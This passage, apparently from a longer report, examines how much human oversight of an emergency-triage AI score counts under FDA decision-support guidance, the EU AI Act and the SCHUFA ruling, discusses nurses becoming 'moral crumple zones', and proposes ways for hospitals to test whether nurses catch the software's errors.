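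### Three legal tests

Officials and judges have had to decide how much a person's involvement counts, though for different purposes.

| Rule | What it settles | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision-support software | Whether software for health professionals escapes regulation as a medical device | Final since January 2026, but not legally binding |
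| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | How companies must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it | Adopted, but the duties start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| SCHUFA ruling of the EU's Court of Justice | When a score counts as an automated decision about a person | Binding since December 2023 |

American law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device since 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse scans or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information of the kind doctors ordinarily discuss, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for the software's recommendations,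 rather than rely primarily on them.

The FDA recommends that companies meet the last criterion by explaining in plain language what information the software uses and how they developed and tested it. The software should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

The triage score would probably fail this criterion however well the company explained it. The FDA thinks people making critical, urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice, and that automation bias increases when they have to act quickly. The company could still sell the software, but it would have to follow the rules for medical devices. A score that sorted routine referrals for next month might pass, even if staff accepted 98 percent of its suggestions without reading the explanation. This is because the criterion concerns what the software is meant to let staff do, although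 the FDA says some developers may need to test this with users.

Two law firms have found weaknesses in the guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency bases its concern about automation bias on a single 2004 paper. The experiment with pathologists partly supports the FDA, since a time limit made them rely more on the AI but didn't lead to more automation-bias errors.

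The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that triage emergency patients. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them. They must enable the person in charge to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

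Under these rules, the company that makes the triage software would have to tell nurses where it tends to fail and include a way to change the score. The hospital would have to train the nurses and give them the authority to make changes. An agreement rate of 98 percent would not show whether the company and the hospital had followed these rules. An inspector would have to check whether nurses can, in practice, act on their doubts about a score.

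Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law makes the company behind the tool responsible for raising awareness of automation bias, when that duty should fall on the hospital instead, or at least as well. The company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse sees. A nurse with 40 seconds per patient may know about automation bias and still have no time to guard against it. If regulators read it generously, the hospital's duty to provide "support" could include giving nurses enough time.

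**The SCHUFA ruling.** SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because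 the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A patient could try the same argument about the triage score, since hours of extra waiting in an emergency department may well be a significant effect. A court could take the 98 percent as a reason to suspect that nurses draw strongly on the score. If the argument succeeded, the hospital would need one of the law's exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter for health data.

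It still wouldn't settle the case, because the judges set no percentage and the first nurse in the example reaches the same figure by assessing every patient herself. If the hospital could show that its nurses recorded their own assessments before seeing the score, it could argue that the score rarely changed anything. The second nurse, who defers to the score in 80 of her 100 disagreements with it, would be much better evidence for the patient.

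### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator in Uber's fatal self-driving crash in Arizona partly fits this description.

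A triage nurse could end up in the same position. Suppose she has two hours in a shift to triage 60 patients, and properly checking the tool's score takes six minutes per patient, so she can check only 20 of them. If one of the other 40 has a heart attack in the waiting room, the hospital can truthfully say that she had the power to change the score, even though she didn't have time to check every patient's.

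Records can make this worse. During the first weeks of AI Consult, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software had produced several red alerts. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they did not appear reliably then. Someone who read only the software's log might conclude the clinician had ignored repeated warnings.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the supervising that the policies require. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and shifts responsibility from the people who chose it to front-line staff.

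Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends this as a promising alternative to relying on individual overseers.

Some people can oversee an algorithm, so Green's conclusion would be too strong if it meant that nobody can. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it had been miscalculated, but they could compare each score with the caller's account. A hospital can't assume that its nurses will do as well if they have less information and less time.

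### Testing the nurse and the software together

Before a hospital relies on nurses to catch its software's errors, it can test whether they do. In a simulation with a normal workload, it could include 20 scores it knows are wrong. If nurses catch 18, their true detection rate is probably between 68 and 99 percent. If they catch three, the hospital shouldn't describe them as a safeguard or blame them for the errors that get through. It should give them more time, improve the software or stop using it.

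The hospital can also run the software silently at first, as Penda did for half of its clinicians, and compare its scores with the nurses' own. In a random sample of cases, it could then ask nurses for their assessment before showing them the score. This is a form of cognitive forcing, and it also records the disagreements that the 98 percent figure leaves out.

Testing a tool only at the start isn't enough. AI Consult made little difference to diagnosis and treatment in its first month, but a bigger one after the coaching. Results can also get worse if the nurses' own skills fade, as may have happened to the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study.

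Once the software is in use, reviewing overrides is an easy way to find out whether they help. In the earlier example, two nurses each changed 20 scores, one correcting an error every time and the other making changes at random. A doctor reviewing those 40 cases would find 20 good changes by the first nurse and about one by the second. The doctor should judge each patient's urgency from the information available at the time, without seeing who gave which score. Later results can mislead, since a patient who was rightly rushed to a doctor may recover so well that the urgency seems unwarranted.

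The hospital should also review some of the accepted scores. Even the better nurse left 30 wrong scores in place, and a random sample of 100 of her accepted scores would contain about three of them. Also, if the hospital reviewed a nurse's work only when she disagreed with the software, she could avoid review by agreeing with it.
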